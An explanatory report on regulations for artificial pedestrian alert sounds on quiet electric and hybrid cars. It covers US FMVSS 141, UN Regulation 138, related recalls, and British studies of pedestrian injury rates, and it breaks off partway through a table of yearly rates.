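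The totals are also relevant to Sauerburger's fear that alert sounds would drown out other traffic. Eleven petrol cars that the agency measured at 10 km/h averaged 57.2 dB(A), several decibels above the minimum for an alert sound. Listeners still heard the artificial four-band sound from farther away than the petrol car. Its levels in that test were slightly higher than the final minimums, but the result suggests that a sound concentrated in well-chosen bands can warn people with less total noise than an engine makes. Carmakers may, however, exceed the minimums.

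### Eight bands, four or two

The 2013 proposal required sound in eight fixed bands, three between 315 and 500 Hz and five between 2,000 and 5,000 Hz. It left out the frequencies in between because street noise is strong there, and a sound would have to be louder to be heard. Carmakers replied that eight bands would produce loud, unpleasant sounds and that two would be enough.

| | Proposal, 2013 | Final rule, 2016 |
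|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Included heavy lorries, buses and motorcycles | Cars, light trucks and vans up to 4,536 kg, and low-speed vehicles |
| Frequency | Eight fixed bands | Any four separated bands, or two with a combined minimum |
| Standing still | Sound whenever the car is on | Sound unless the car is in Park |
| Cue to changing speed | Pitch rises by 1% per km/h | Volume rises by at least 3 dB per step of 10 km/h |
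| Same model, same sound | Levels within 3 dB in each band | Same equipment and software |
| Crossover speed | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |

Several bands are useful because street noise varies. A passing lorry may mask low frequencies and leave high ones audible, while fast traffic may do the reverse. NHTSA used background recordings from 17 places along Centre Street in Newton, Massachusetts, including junctions, side streets and driveways, to find out how many bands were enough. Volpe scaled all the recordings to 55 dB(A) so they differed only in their mix of frequencies. The model then predicted how often a pedestrian would hear at least one band of an alert sound if every band just met the minimum.

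| Number of bands | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of backgrounds in which people would hear the sound | 55% | 81% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A pedestrian's chances of hearing each band are almost independent. If they were fully independent and each were 55%, the chance of hearing at least one of $n$ bands would be $1-0.45^n$. This gives 80% for two bands, 91% for three and 96% for four, and further bands add little. The agency settled on four bands, which a carmaker can choose anywhere from 315 to 5,000 Hz provided that none are next to each other and that they span at least nine bands. Its evidence on masking came from a single street, and the percentages are the model's predictions, since nobody listened to these combinations.

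For the two-band option, the carmakers' associations had proposed a minimum level in each band and a minimum for the sound as a whole. But a manufacturer could reach the overall minimum by adding sound at many frequencies that was too faint to hear. The model predicted that at 20 km/h people would hear a sound made this way in only about 35% of the Newton backgrounds. NHTSA therefore counted only the energy in the two bands and raised the combined minimum, from 58 to 61 dB(A) at 20 km/h in its calculations. After that change, every two-band combination it examined was audible in about 97% of backgrounds.

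One of the two bands must be below 1,000 Hz and the other at or above it. Nissan had explained that this helps because many older people no longer hear high frequencies well and need the lower band, while people with normal hearing can use the higher one.

Carmakers also persuaded the agency to change how it checked that two cars of the same model sound alike. The Society of Automotive Engineers submitted recordings of two completely different sounds with the same total level and nearly the same average mix of frequencies, so a test of levels could have passed them as identical. The final rule requires cars of the same model to use the same equipment and software, including the same digital sound file if there is one.

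### Standing still and reversing

The carmakers' main complaint, besides the crossover speed, was that cars would have to make a sound while standing still. Volkswagen argued that a stationary car endangers nobody. Mercedes suggested a brief, louder sound when the driver takes a foot off the brake. Nissan analysed thirty traffic situations and concluded that a humming stationary car would make a dangerous moving car harder to hear in twenty of them and easier to hear in only two.

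Organisations of blind people wanted quiet cars to make a sound while stopped. A pedestrian who hears an idling car knows that it may pull away, and the sound of cars waiting across the street shows how wide the street is and helps the pedestrian walk straight. NHTSA staff had trained with white canes at the National Federation of the Blind's headquarters in Baltimore and found that they needed to hear idling cars to tell whether a vehicle was at the junction.

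NHTSA sided with the blind organisations, partly because Congress's definition of an alert sound covers a vehicle's "operation", and the agency concluded that a car waiting in gear is in operation. It also doubted that a blind pedestrian would step out in front of a stationary car in the situations Nissan had described, but it did not test this, so the masking question remained open. The crash data included too few cases for the agency to show that hybrids hit more pedestrians when starting from a stop.

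The agency did relax the requirement for parked cars. An automatic doesn't have to make a sound in Park, and neither does a manual with its parking brake on. Carmakers had also complained that the proposed sound for a stationary car, 49 dB(A) in total, was louder than an idling engine. The final minimum is lower, at 43 to 47 dB(A).

The minimum sound level for a reversing car is 3 dB lower than for a car moving forward at 10 km/h. A speaker at the front is poorly placed to warn people behind a reversing car. In the agency's measurements, petrol cars were 6 to 10 dB quieter behind than in front, while electric and hybrid cars with speakers were 12 to 15 dB quieter.

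### Pitch, volume and what a test can measure

An engine's pitch rises as the car speeds up, which helps pedestrians tell whether the car is accelerating or slowing. The 2013 proposal therefore required the alert sound's pitch to rise with speed. Carmakers' associations and two organisations of blind people also supported this in a joint letter in February 2014. NHTSA agreed that a rising pitch was useful but dropped the requirement because it could not find an acceptable way to test for it.

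Tyres also produce tones that rise with speed, so a technician has to decide which tones in a recording belong to the alert. The carmaker or an acoustics expert could identify them, but US vehicle safety standards have to be objective. A federal court had endorsed the view that officials must be able to establish compliance "without recourse to any subjective determination". The agency tried unsuccessfully to automate how the tones are identified.

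It required a rise in volume instead. For each speed, the tester takes the measured level $L_i$ in each of the thirteen bands, subtracts the minimum $M_i$ for a standing car, and combines the results:

$$S = 10\log_{10}\sum_{i=1}^{13}10^{(L_i-M_i)/10}.$$

The sound level $S$ must increase by at least 3 dB from standing to 10 km/h, from 10 to 20 km/h, and again from 20 to 30 km/h. The agency chose 3 dB because it is the smallest change an untrained listener can notice. Without this rule, a carmaker could have met every minimum by playing the loudest required sound at all speeds, and pedestrians would have heard no difference when the car braked.

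Volume is a poorer cue to a car's speed than pitch. A car approaching at a steady speed gets about 6 dB louder as it goes from 10 metres away to 5, twice the increase that the rule requires for an extra 10 km/h. The pedestrian therefore has to judge how much of the change comes from the car getting closer and how much from it speeding up. NHTSA conceded that pitch would be a more certain guide and encouraged carmakers to use it voluntarily.

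### Why the sound continues up to 30 km/h

Carmakers wanted the requirement to end at 20 km/h, as in Japanese and European guidelines. They relied on tests by JASIC, a Japanese vehicle standards body. JASIC had driven six cars past a microphone with the engine running, then let them coast past with it off. Above about 20 km/h, the engine made little difference to the sound level.

NHTSA repeated the experiment with eleven petrol cars.

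| Speed | Engine on | Engine off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 57.2 dB(A) | 49.2 dB(A) | 8.0 dB |
| 20 km/h | 62.4 dB(A) | 60.2 dB(A) | 2.2 dB |
| 30 km/h | 67.7 dB(A) | 66.7 dB(A) | 1.0 dB |

At 20 km/h, nine of the eleven cars were within 3 dB of their engine-on sound level, a difference too small for most people to notice. If an electric car only has to be as loud as a petrol one, these figures support the carmakers.

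The agency put more weight on whether a pedestrian would hear the car in time. It compared the coasting cars' sound with its own thresholds. At 20 km/h, only a Ford Focus reached the threshold in any band, but at 30 km/h at least ten of the eleven cars did. The Act defines crossover speed by the need for an alert sound, so this comparison fits the definition better than JASIC's does.

However, 30 km/h is not a natural boundary. At that speed, seven of the coasting cars reached the threshold in only one band, and the Newton analysis predicts that people would hear one band in only 55% of backgrounds. Those seven cars would have failed the standard, which requires at least two bands. The agency also argued that some roads and tyres are quieter than those in its tests, and that drivers turn and pull out at speeds up to at least 30 km/h. It could not estimate how many injuries the extra 10 km/h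 would prevent, because the crash files did not record the cars' speeds. A car that meets the minimums without its alert may switch the alert off at a lower speed.

Some petrol cars fall short of the minimum sound levels even with their engines running, and members of the public asked why the rule should not cover them. NHTSA answered that engine noise includes sounds outside the regulated bands and pulses in a way that helps people notice it, so a petrol car can fail the measurement and still be easy to hear. NHTSA had not yet completed the study of quiet petrol cars that Congress had ordered.

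### The test on the track

Compliance tests take place outdoors, on asphalt that meets an international specification. A driver passes the microphones at close to 10, 20 and 30 km/h. Technicians also record the car standing still, once in a forward gear and once in reverse. They test reverse at a standstill because a moving test is difficult to carry out. They then correct the recordings for background noise, split them into one-third octave bands and average four valid runs.

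Carmakers preferred to test in indoor chambers with sound-absorbing walls, where the car's wheels turn on rollers and no wind or birdsong interferes. NHTSA compared indoor and outdoor tests, though not always with the same cars, and found that indoor levels tended to be higher, especially at 20 and 30 km/h, probably because tyres make noise on the rollers. It kept the outdoor test, which it considered more representative of what pedestrians hear.

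Outdoor tests are not perfectly repeatable either. Researchers measured one Ford Fusion twice a month from April to October 2012 and also tested it at two other tracks. Their 95% margin of error for a total level was between 1.3 and 2.4 dB, depending on the speed. The published minimums include an adjustment for this variation. The road surface had a larger effect. One ordinary asphalt absorbed so much sound that the car measured significantly quieter at low speed, and two others increased tyre noise. The sound a pedestrian hears on such streets will therefore differ somewhat from the track measurements.

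### What the agency expected to gain

In 2013 NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 2,790 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists over the life of one year's new vehicles, at a cost of $23.6 million. Its final estimate, for vehicles of the 2020 model year, was 2,390 injuries prevented at a cost of about $42 million. Of this, $39.3 million was for alert equipment in some 530,000 vehicles, and most of the rest was for the fuel needed to carry the equipment's weight. Installing and running the equipment would cost about $130 for a hybrid that had none and about $55 for an electric car.

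To estimate the injuries, NHTSA returned to state crash files, which now ran to 2011 and contained 68,950 hybrids, 420 of which had hit pedestrians. After adjusting for city size, driver age, vehicle age, calendar year and whether the car was making a low-speed manoeuvre, it found that hybrids were 1.18 times as likely as petrol cars to hit a pedestrian and 1.51 times as likely to hit a cyclist. As in 2013, the agency attributed the whole excess to silence. Assuming that hybrids and electric cars would make up 4% of registered vehicles, it estimated that silence would cause 2,464 injuries. It then reduced this to 2,390, or 97% of the original figure, to allow for alert sounds that people would not hear. The Newton analysis gave the same percentage for a four-band sound.

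The adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they do not show that quietness caused the remaining difference. The agency moved hybrid Honda Civics and Accords into the petrol group because their engines always run while the car is moving. Yet in Wu and colleagues' study, the hybrid Civic had a larger excess of pedestrian crashes than the Prius. If the Civic's engine was running whenever the car moved, silence can explain little of that excess, and some other difference in the cars, their drivers or the places they drove must explain the rest.

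The agency left deaths out of its estimate. Hybrid and electric vehicles killed 53 pedestrians between 2001 and 2009, but about two-thirds of the deaths with a known speed limit were on roads with limits above 35 mph, where an alert sound would make no difference. In 2008 these vehicles killed fewer pedestrians per registered vehicle than petrol ones. The agency also counted no benefit from adding sounds to fully electric cars, because it expected their makers to add them anyway. It described blind people's need to travel independently as a further reason for the rule but put no dollar value on it.

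Adding 11 injuries involving low-speed vehicles brought the total to 2,401, which NHTSA treated as equivalent to 32 lives. It valued the benefits at $320 million, discounted at 3% a year. More than half, $178 million, came from injuries to cyclists, for which the evidence that silence was responsible is weakest. Without the cyclists, the benefit is about $140 million, still more than three times the cost. The rule's benefits would therefore cover its cost if silence caused only about 30% of the excess in pedestrian injuries, which is much easier to defend than the agency's assumption that silence caused all of it.

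### Petitions and delay

The final rule gave carmakers until 1 September 2018 to fit compliant sounds to half of their new hybrid and electric vehicles, and until 1 September 2019 to fit them to all. Carmakers petitioned for changes, and in February 2018 the agency extended both deadlines by a year. It also allowed different trim levels of the same model to have different sounds, but it kept the crossover speed at 30 km/h. During the coronavirus pandemic, it postponed full compliance again, from September 2020 to 1 March 2021, ten years after the Act became law.

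## International rules and the dispute over silencing or changing the sound, 2010–2026

By the time the US standard took full effect in 2021, Japan and Europe were following a different one. It grew out of voluntary guidelines that Japan's transport ministry issued in January 2010, a year before Congress's Act became law. The guidelines called for a sound that people would associate with a moving vehicle and that would play automatically in reverse and from a standing start up to about 20 km/h. They also allowed a switch to turn the sound off. European and UN rules kept the 20 km/h limit and, for several years, also allowed the switch.

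### Regulation 138 beside the US rule

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments from Europe and well beyond agree on common vehicle rules. The forum adopted a regulation on quiet vehicles in March 2016, and it came into force that October. By March 2025, 59 parties applied it, according to *UN R138* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States takes part in the discussions but keeps its own standard.

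The UN column below comes from UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017). All levels are in dB(A), 2 metres from the car's path.

| | UN Regulation 138 | US standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds covered | Above 0 and up to 20 km/h | 0 to 30 km/h |
| Minimum total at 10 km/h | 50 | 49–53 |
| Minimum total at 20 km/h | 56 | 55–59 |
| Minimum total in reverse | 47 | 46–50 |
| Maximum | 75, driving forward | None |
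| Frequency | Two of 16 bands from 160 to 5,000 Hz, one of them at or below 1,600 Hz | Four of 13 bands from 315 to 5,000 Hz, or two with a combined minimum |
| Cue to changing speed | One tone rises by at least 0.8% per km/h | Volume rises by at least 3 dB per step of 10 km/h |
| Standing still | Sound optional | Sound unless the car is in Park |
| Sounds the driver can choose from | Any number | One |

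The US totals are the overall levels of a four-band sound that just meets the minimum in each band. The UN rule is easier to meet, although its totals are similar. At the five US frequencies listed in the previous section, the UN minimum for a single band is 1 to 5 dB lower than the US minimum at 10 km/h and 2 to 7 dB lower at 20 km/h, and a car has to reach it in only two bands.

The UN total also adds less protection than it appears to. Two bands at their minimum levels come to at most 49 dB(A) at 10 km/h and 54 at 20 km/h, so a car needs more sound to reach the required totals of 50 and 56. That sound can be at any frequency, including ones where street noise hides it. NHTSA had rejected a similar proposal from US carmakers for this reason. At 20 km/h, tyre noise will usually supply the extra sound anyway. The petrol cars that NHTSA tested with their engines off were well above the UN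 total at that speed, yet only one reached the agency's hearing threshold in any band.

A car without a speaker is exempt from the UN test's frequency and pitch checks if its overall sound level is at least 3 dB above each minimum. Few electric cars are likely to qualify, because tyres are too quiet at 10 km/h. The cars NHTSA measured coasting at that speed averaged 49.2 dB(A), below the 53 dB(A) the exemption requires.

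The UN rule is stricter than the American one on pitch. It requires at least one tone to rise by about 12%, or roughly two semitones, as the car speeds up from 5 to 20 km/h. NHTSA wanted a similar requirement but dropped it because it could not find an objective way to test for it. The difference probably comes from how the two systems enforce their rules. Under the UN system, a manufacturer submits a car to an official test service before selling it, and the testers can ask which tone is supposed to change. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator must be able to prove a violation afterwards without their help.

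### Europe, Australia and India

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1576* (2017) wrote the UN limits into EU law. New electric and hybrid designs had to have an alert sound from July 2019, and all new electric and hybrid cars from July 2021. The EU added requirements that the sound resemble that of a petrol or diesel vehicle of the same category and not exceed the "approximate sound level" of a petrol or diesel passenger car driven in the same way, though the law gives no figure for that level.

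The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 113/00* (2024) applies to new models from 1 November 2025 and to all new vehicles from 1 November 2026. It covers heavy lorries and buses, which NHTSA left out of its final rule. Manufacturers may follow either the UN or the US standard, so some electric cars in Australia may hum while stopped at traffic lights and others may be silent. A 2024 draft from the Bureau of Indian Standards draws on the UN regulation.

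### Who may silence the car

The first UN text allowed manufacturers to fit a pause function, which let drivers temporarily silence the alert sound. The owner's manual had to warn drivers to use it only where there was an "obvious lack of necessity" for a sound and they were certain that no pedestrians were close by. On an empty road at night, for example, the sound warns nobody and may wake people. The car had to show the driver clearly that the sound was off, and the sound had to come back on the next time the car started.

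These conditions left the decision to the driver, who is poorly placed to make it. Silencing the car gives the driver quiet but puts at risk any pedestrian the driver has overlooked. Drivers also cannot reliably tell by looking around whether the sound is needed, because it is partly meant to warn people they have not seen. And a driver who pauses the sound on an empty lane may forget to turn it back on when reaching a busy street.

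Japan led the move to ban the pause function, although its own guidelines had allowed a switch. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to Regulation No. 138* (2016) record the discussions. In February 2016, before the regulation was adopted, Japan's delegate told the UN working party on noise that the sound was critical for cyclists and pedestrians, especially those with impaired vision, and proposed the ban. The World Blind Union, an international federation of blind people's organisations, backed Japan and objected to a switch that could defeat a safety device. The working party asked for better wording, and in September Japan returned with a joint proposal with OICA, the international carmakers' association. Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States supported the ban, and the working party agreed to it. The regulation came into force a month later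 with the pause function still in it, and the forum adopted the ban as an amendment in March 2017.

EU law moved from requiring an off switch to banning it. For car designs approved before July 2019, any alert system that a manufacturer chose to fit had to have one within the driver's easy reach. The 2017 law made the switch optional on newer designs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/839* (2019) then banned it on designs approved from September 2021 and on all new cars registered from September 2023. The ban does not apply to cars already sold, so some will keep their switches.

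Drivers in countries that follow the UN rule still have some control over the sound. A manufacturer may offer several sounds or volume settings, as long as each one passes the test. Manufacturers may also program the system to switch on or off by region, according to local law.

### One sound for each model

US law has never allowed a pause function, and until now it has not allowed drivers to choose a sound either. The restriction on choice is based on an ambiguous sentence in the law. Congress let manufacturers give each vehicle "one or more sounds", but required every vehicle of the same make and model to have the same "sound or set of ...". When NHTSA wrote the standard, it took a "set" to mean different sounds for different situations, such as standing still or reversing, while carmakers took it to mean a range of sounds the driver could choose from.

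In 2014 the carmakers' associations, the National Federation of the Blind and the American Council of the Blind jointly asked for a reasonable number of sound choices. NHTSA replied in 2016 that the Act did not allow this. The carmakers petitioned again in 2017, arguing that no single sound would please every buyer of a given model, and suggested a limit of five. By September 2019 the agency had come to accept that the relevant sentence in the Act had more than one possible meaning. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 141* proposed to let manufacturers install as many sounds as they liked. Each sound would have to meet the same minimum levels, so in theory pedestrians would be no worse off.

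Many blind people opposed letting owners choose the sound. The Perkins School for the Blind in Massachusetts submitted 554 comments from students, staff and others. More than half used nearly the same words, asking for consistent sounds set by a national body and opposing a menu of sounds for owners. Another 109 called for a single uniform sound. The American Council of the Blind had by then turned against choice and argued that people need a uniform sound to identify an electric car quickly. The Seeing Eye, which trains guide dogs, wanted every manufacturer to use the same sound. The National Federation of the Blind still sided with the carmakers, because it thought drivers would put up with the sound more readily if they could choose it.

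In March 2022 the Federation and the carmakers also argued to the agency that online guides and videos already showed owners how to disconnect the speaker, and that an owner who disliked a sound would rather choose another than disable the system. Experts from General Motors and Toyota had raised the same worry in 2011. NHTSA's standard cannot stop owners from disconnecting the speaker themselves, because it binds manufacturers, dealers and repair shops but not private owners working on their own cars. Individual states may set rules for owners.

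NHTSA refused the change in July 2022. It called the tampering argument speculative and noted that the most vocal critics of alert sounds had asked for silence, not a nicer sound. Nobody had supplied evidence that a choice of sounds would make buyers more willing to accept the cars, or that pedestrians would still recognise the cars. The agency conceded that opponents of the proposal had no research either, and chose to "err on the side of caution". It also thought that limiting manufacturers to one sound would encourage them to pick one that most people can tolerate, while a long menu could include obscure sounds that please a few owners.

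Caution is a defensible reason for limiting drivers' choice of sound, because pedestrians would suffer if choice made cars harder to recognise, while a driver stuck with a dull hum loses very little. That reasoning weakens if enough drivers cut the wire to silence the hum, and nobody had counted how many do.

However, the sameness requirement does little to help people recognise cars. It stops two cars of the same model and trim from sounding different, but it lets a manufacturer give each model a different sound. Most of the Perkins commenters wanted a consistent sound across all cars, which neither the US rule nor the UN rule provides. Countries under the UN rule had allowed driver-selectable sounds since 2016, so researchers could have compared how well pedestrians recognise cars there and in the United States, but neither side offered NHTSA such a comparison.

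### What happens when the sound is missing

Under the American system of self-certification, enforcement happens mostly through recalls, in which a manufacturer repairs cars it has already sold. The best-known case involved Tesla's Boombox feature, which let owners play music and other sounds through the same outside speaker as the alert. The alert met the standard when played by itself, but these sounds could drown it out while the car was moving, so Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars in February 2022. A software update disabled the feature whenever the car was in gear.

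More recent recalls show how many ways there are to fail.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Equinox EV, December 2025 | 81,177 | Volume may change too little between standing still and moving slowly |
| Lincoln Nautilus hybrid, 2026 | 48,141 | Audio software error can silence the alert at random below 30 km/h |
| Denago EV, June 2026 | 34,136 | Alert may be missing when the vehicle moves |

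General Motors describes the Equinox fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V878* (2025). The fault concerns the rule that volume must rise with speed. A car can break that rule while being loud enough at every speed, and a pedestrian would be unlikely to notice, so someone had to measure the sound to find the fault. NHTSA also published the Nautilus fault, which is harder to catch because a car that loses its sound at random may pass any single test.

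The Denago recall is less reassuring. *Missing pedestrian warning sounds/fmvss 141* (2026) lists small electric vehicles from the 2024 to 2026 model years, so the company had been selling vehicles that might make no sound for about two years before it reported them. Recall counts leave out such failures until someone finds them.

Once a manufacturer reports a fault, most owners get the repair. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V153* (2026) shows that within two years Tesla had fixed 6,510 of 6,557 cars with a muted alert. Chrysler began notifying owners about missing sounds in June 2025 and had repaired 7,287 of 8,390 vehicles by the end of March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V389* (2026).

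### The case for less noise

An alert sound reaches people who are not about to cross the road, including residents with their windows open, and it plays even when the street is empty. Electric motors can make towns quieter, especially at low speeds, because tyres produce most of the noise at higher speeds. The law now requires cars to add sound at those low speeds.

The objection is much stronger against the loudest sound the UN rule permits than against the minimum it requires. Suppose an electric car's tyres make 49 dB(A) at 10 km/h, as those of the coasting petrol cars did, and its speaker adds two bands at the minimum level. The total is about 52 dB(A), some 5 dB below the average petrol car with its engine running. At the rule's ceiling of 75 dB(A), the electric car would be almost 18 dB louder than that petrol car and emit about 60 times as much sound power. The ceiling corresponds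 to 66 dB(A) at 7.5 metres, which was the lowest maximum in any of the vehicle regulations under the same international agreement. UNECE did not derive it from what pedestrians need to hear. The EU's requirement that the sound be no louder than an ordinary car is far stricter, if authorities enforce it.

People disagree more sharply about sound from stationary cars. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R138* (2023), several delegates at a 2023 meeting of the working party worried about its effect on the environment. Some asked whether petrol cars with stop-start systems, which shut the engine off at red lights, were a danger too. If they are not, it is hard to see why a stationary electric car must make a sound, and if they are, a rule for electric cars alone will solve only part of the problem of silent cars at junctions.

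The World Blind Union answered that blind people need to hear a car when it is stationary and at speeds up to 32 km/h (20 mph), and submitted comments on minimum and maximum loudness and on the pause switch. Other delegates reported accidents they blamed on silent stationary cars, but the meeting summary gives no numbers. By then, the task force revising the regulation was leaning towards banning the sound when an automatic car is in Park, but was still undecided about cars stopped in gear. In 2016, NHTSA had required a sound from cars stopped in gear but not from cars in Park.

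### The revision of Regulation 138

The working party agreed on a new version, the 02 series of amendments, in February 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R138* (2024) describes a compromise that left several parties uneasy. The World Blind Union welcomed a compulsory sound in reverse and an optional one when the car is stationary or travelling above 20 km/h. Carmakers objected to a limit on the sound between 20 and 50 km/h and to a definition of "natural sound" that they thought favoured some technologies over others. The European Commission had been willing to support an earlier draft but complained that the final one moved the alert sound further from its safety purpose.

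That September the Commission proposed a replacement. It would make the sound compulsory up to 30 km/h, ban it above that speed, raise the minimum levels at low speed and lower the maximum levels. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the aim was to limit the sound to "what is strictly necessary for safety". The proposal would give blind pedestrians nearly all the speed range they had asked for and deal with the excess loudness that makes the noise objection persuasive. But Japan asked for scientific evidence, and Italy wanted an analysis of the environmental costs and benefits. Their requests were fair, since the proposal would change every main limit in the regulation at once.

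The Commission also wanted work to start on alternatives to sound. A footnote in the regulation had postponed measures such as pedestrian detection until the acoustic rules were finished, and GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal to delete the footnote. Detection could reduce noise in towns, but it would not help blind pedestrians decide when to cross.

Later changes were smaller. In March 2025 the forum voted 36 to 0 to apply the 75 dB(A) ceiling to reversing cars and to cars stopped in reverse gear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 2 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) would adapt the regulation to self-driving vehicles. Some of these can travel equally well in either direction, so they need a definition of "forward".

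A related negotiation concerns artificial sounds that manufacturers add to a car's exterior for reasons other than alerting pedestrians. GlobalAutoRegs' *RD-ASEP informal group status report to GRBP* records that, at a meeting in February 2026, the French delegate praised draft rules that would keep such a sound off until the driver turns it on. The alert sound, by contrast, comes on automatically, and the driver cannot turn it off.

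In the United States, the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation included the alert sound standard in its May 2025 requests for deregulation. According to the law firm Sidley (2026), the Department of Transportation's July 2026 rulemaking agenda focused on self-driving vehicles and gave other work low priority, with some exceptions such as fuel economy. NHTSA was still enforcing the standard that summer, and wrote to Denago about the silent vehicles in a letter dated 18 June (*Missing Pedestrian Warning Sounds/FMVSS 141*, 2026).

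## What casualty records show about quiet cars and alert sounds, 2024–2025

NHTSA based its forecast of about 2,400 prevented injuries on crash files that did not record how far the cars had travelled. Researchers in Great Britain can use travel surveys and odometer readings to estimate the mileage of each type of car, then calculate pedestrian injuries per mile driven. Two British studies did this with the same police database, STATS19, and reached conclusions that look contradictory.

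*Pedestrian safety on the road to net zero* (Edwards, Moore and Higgins, 2024) found that electric and hybrid cars injured pedestrians at 2.15 times the rate of petrol and diesel cars. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* (Wadud, 2025) found no difference in the rate between fully electric cars and conventional ones. The rates below are pedestrian casualties per billion miles.

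| | Edwards and colleagues, 2013–2017 | Wadud, 2014–2018 | Wadud, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully electric | 51.6, together with hybrids | 137.2 | 57.8 |
| Hybrid | 51.6, together with fully electric | 201.6 | 120.1 |
| Petrol and diesel | 24.0 | 73.6 | 58.9 |

The studies mostly agree about hybrids. Edwards and colleagues grouped electric cars with hybrids, and almost all the cars in that group were hybrids. In 2017, 0.12% of British cars were fully electric and 1.23% were hybrids. Wadud counted about 150 pedestrians injured by fully electric cars between 2014 and 2018, and about 2,640 injured by hybrids. Combining the two types in his figures for those years gives about 2.7 times the rate for conventional cars, a larger excess than Edwards and colleagues found.

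Wadud found that fully electric cars injured 996 pedestrians in the five years from 2019. Their pedestrian injury rate was 0.99 times that of conventional cars (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.08), while hybrids still had about twice the conventional rate.

### Why the petrol baselines differ

Petrol and diesel cars should have roughly the same casualty rate in both studies, but Wadud's figure for 2019–2023 is more than twice the figure from Edwards and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers counted miles.

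Edwards and colleagues multiplied the number of registered cars by an average annual mileage from the National Travel Survey, which gives a total of about 604 billion miles a year for all cars. That total is about 2.4 times the official figure. The government's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2014* put car traffic at 244.5 billion miles that year, and its *Provisional road traffic estimates, Great Britain* gave 253.5 billion for the year to June 2017. Wadud instead started from the official traffic estimates.

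The likely cause is double counting. Edwards and colleagues estimated urban and rural mileage separately, then added the two. For petrol and diesel cars, the estimates were about 264 billion urban miles and 334 billion rural miles a year. Britain had roughly 30 million cars, so these equal about 8,800 urban and 11,100 rural miles per car. Either figure would be plausible as a car's total mileage for the year, so the study may have counted the entire fleet twice, once at an urban average and once at a rural one.

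They also treated missing data differently. The database did not give the vehicle's fuel type for 22,829 (24%) of the pedestrians hit by cars or taxis. Edwards and colleagues left these people out of their main calculation, whereas Wadud divided such cases among the three types of car in proportion to the cases where the type was known.

Correcting for both differences makes the two baselines similar. Assuming all the unknown vehicles ran on petrol or diesel raises the rate from 24.0 to 31.6 per billion miles. Dividing the same casualties by the official mileage gives about 76, close to Wadud's 73.6 for 2014–2018. The casualty rate for conventional cars later fell to 58.9.

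Neither double counting nor the unknown vehicles explains much of the excess among hybrids. Double counting would inflate the mileage of every type of car, so its effect largely cancels out when one rate is divided by another. The ratio is still 2.15 if the unknown vehicles are shared out in proportion, and it would be 1.63 even if all of them were conventional. Vejdirektoratet (2025), the Danish road authority, counts unknown vehicles as conventional and acknowledges that this slightly understates the share of electric cars in crashes.

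The true ratio could also be well above 2.15 if police failed to identify electric and hybrid cars more often than other cars. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study suggesting pedestrians may be twice as likely to be hit*, pointed out that the unknown vehicles greatly outnumbered the electric and hybrid ones.

### Hybrids, minicabs and city streets

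Edwards and colleagues found that electric and hybrid cars injured pedestrians in towns at 2.69 times the rate of conventional cars. In rural areas the ratio was 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. They took these results as support for the theory that street noise hides quiet cars. Their abstract says that these cars were three times as dangerous in towns, but the figure behind that claim, 2.97, is the urban ratio divided by the rural one rather than the urban ratio itself.

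The contrast between town and country depends on how many miles the cars drove in each. According to the study's mileage figures, electric and hybrid cars did 38% of their driving in towns, compared with 44% for petrol and diesel cars. That is surprising because the first group is mostly hybrids, which are popular with British taxi and minicab drivers. If that group had driven the same total mileage but done 64% of it in towns, its ratio would have been about 1.6 in both places. At 80%, it would have been about 1.3 in towns and 2.8 in the country, the reverse of the published pattern.

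Taxi work could also inflate Wadud's rate for hybrids. He assumed that the average hybrid travels as far as the average car, but he says that hybrid taxis and minicabs travel three to four times as far as a typical private car. Undercounting hybrids' miles makes them look more dangerous per mile than they are. But taxis and minicabs would have to make up between a third and a half of all hybrids to explain the whole difference between 120.1 and 58.9. That seems too many, so some of the difference probably has another cause.

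City driving is an obvious possible explanation for the higher rate among electric and hybrid cars. In Edwards and colleagues' data, petrol and diesel cars injured pedestrians about nine times as often per mile in towns as in the country. A petrol car driven only in towns would injure 47.8 pedestrians per billion miles, close to the 51.6 they found for electric and hybrid cars. Even within towns, a minicab working around stations and bars will meet more pedestrians than a car on a suburban commute.

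Edwards and colleagues also raised the possibility that some of the excess comes from the drivers, because younger drivers have more collisions and may be more likely to own electric cars. The evidence on ownership is thin. It comes from a web page by a company called Barriers Direct, and it concerns electric cars, when most of the cars in the study were hybrids. Kevin McConway, a statistician who commented for the Science Media Centre, said more broadly that the study cannot show why the rates differ.

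Quietness may still have contributed. NHTSA had found 18% more pedestrian crashes among hybrids after adjusting for city size and driver age, though that adjustment could not fully account for where people drove.

*How do pedestrians interact with electric and non electric vehicles*, a Danish conference abstract, cites Norwegian research that found electric and hybrid cars crashed with pedestrians and cyclists at 1.5 times the rate of other cars. Wadud says this research compared the share of each type's crashes that involved pedestrians, so city driving could inflate the result, as in the early US studies. He also cites a Virginia study covering 2017 to 2023 that found no such difference between electric and conventional cars.

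### Did the alert sound reduce casualties?

Alert sounds became compulsory on new electric and hybrid models in Britain in July 2019. Between 2014–2018 and 2019–2023, the casualty rate fell by 58% for fully electric cars, 40% for hybrids and 20% for conventional cars. Wadud inferred from the larger falls for electric and hybrid cars that the sound "likely contributed", but added that the data could not support a firm conclusion. His university's press release, *EVs 'just as safe for pedestrians'*, stated without this caveat that the sound reduces the risk.

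The yearly rates, again per billion miles, fit that claim poorly.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
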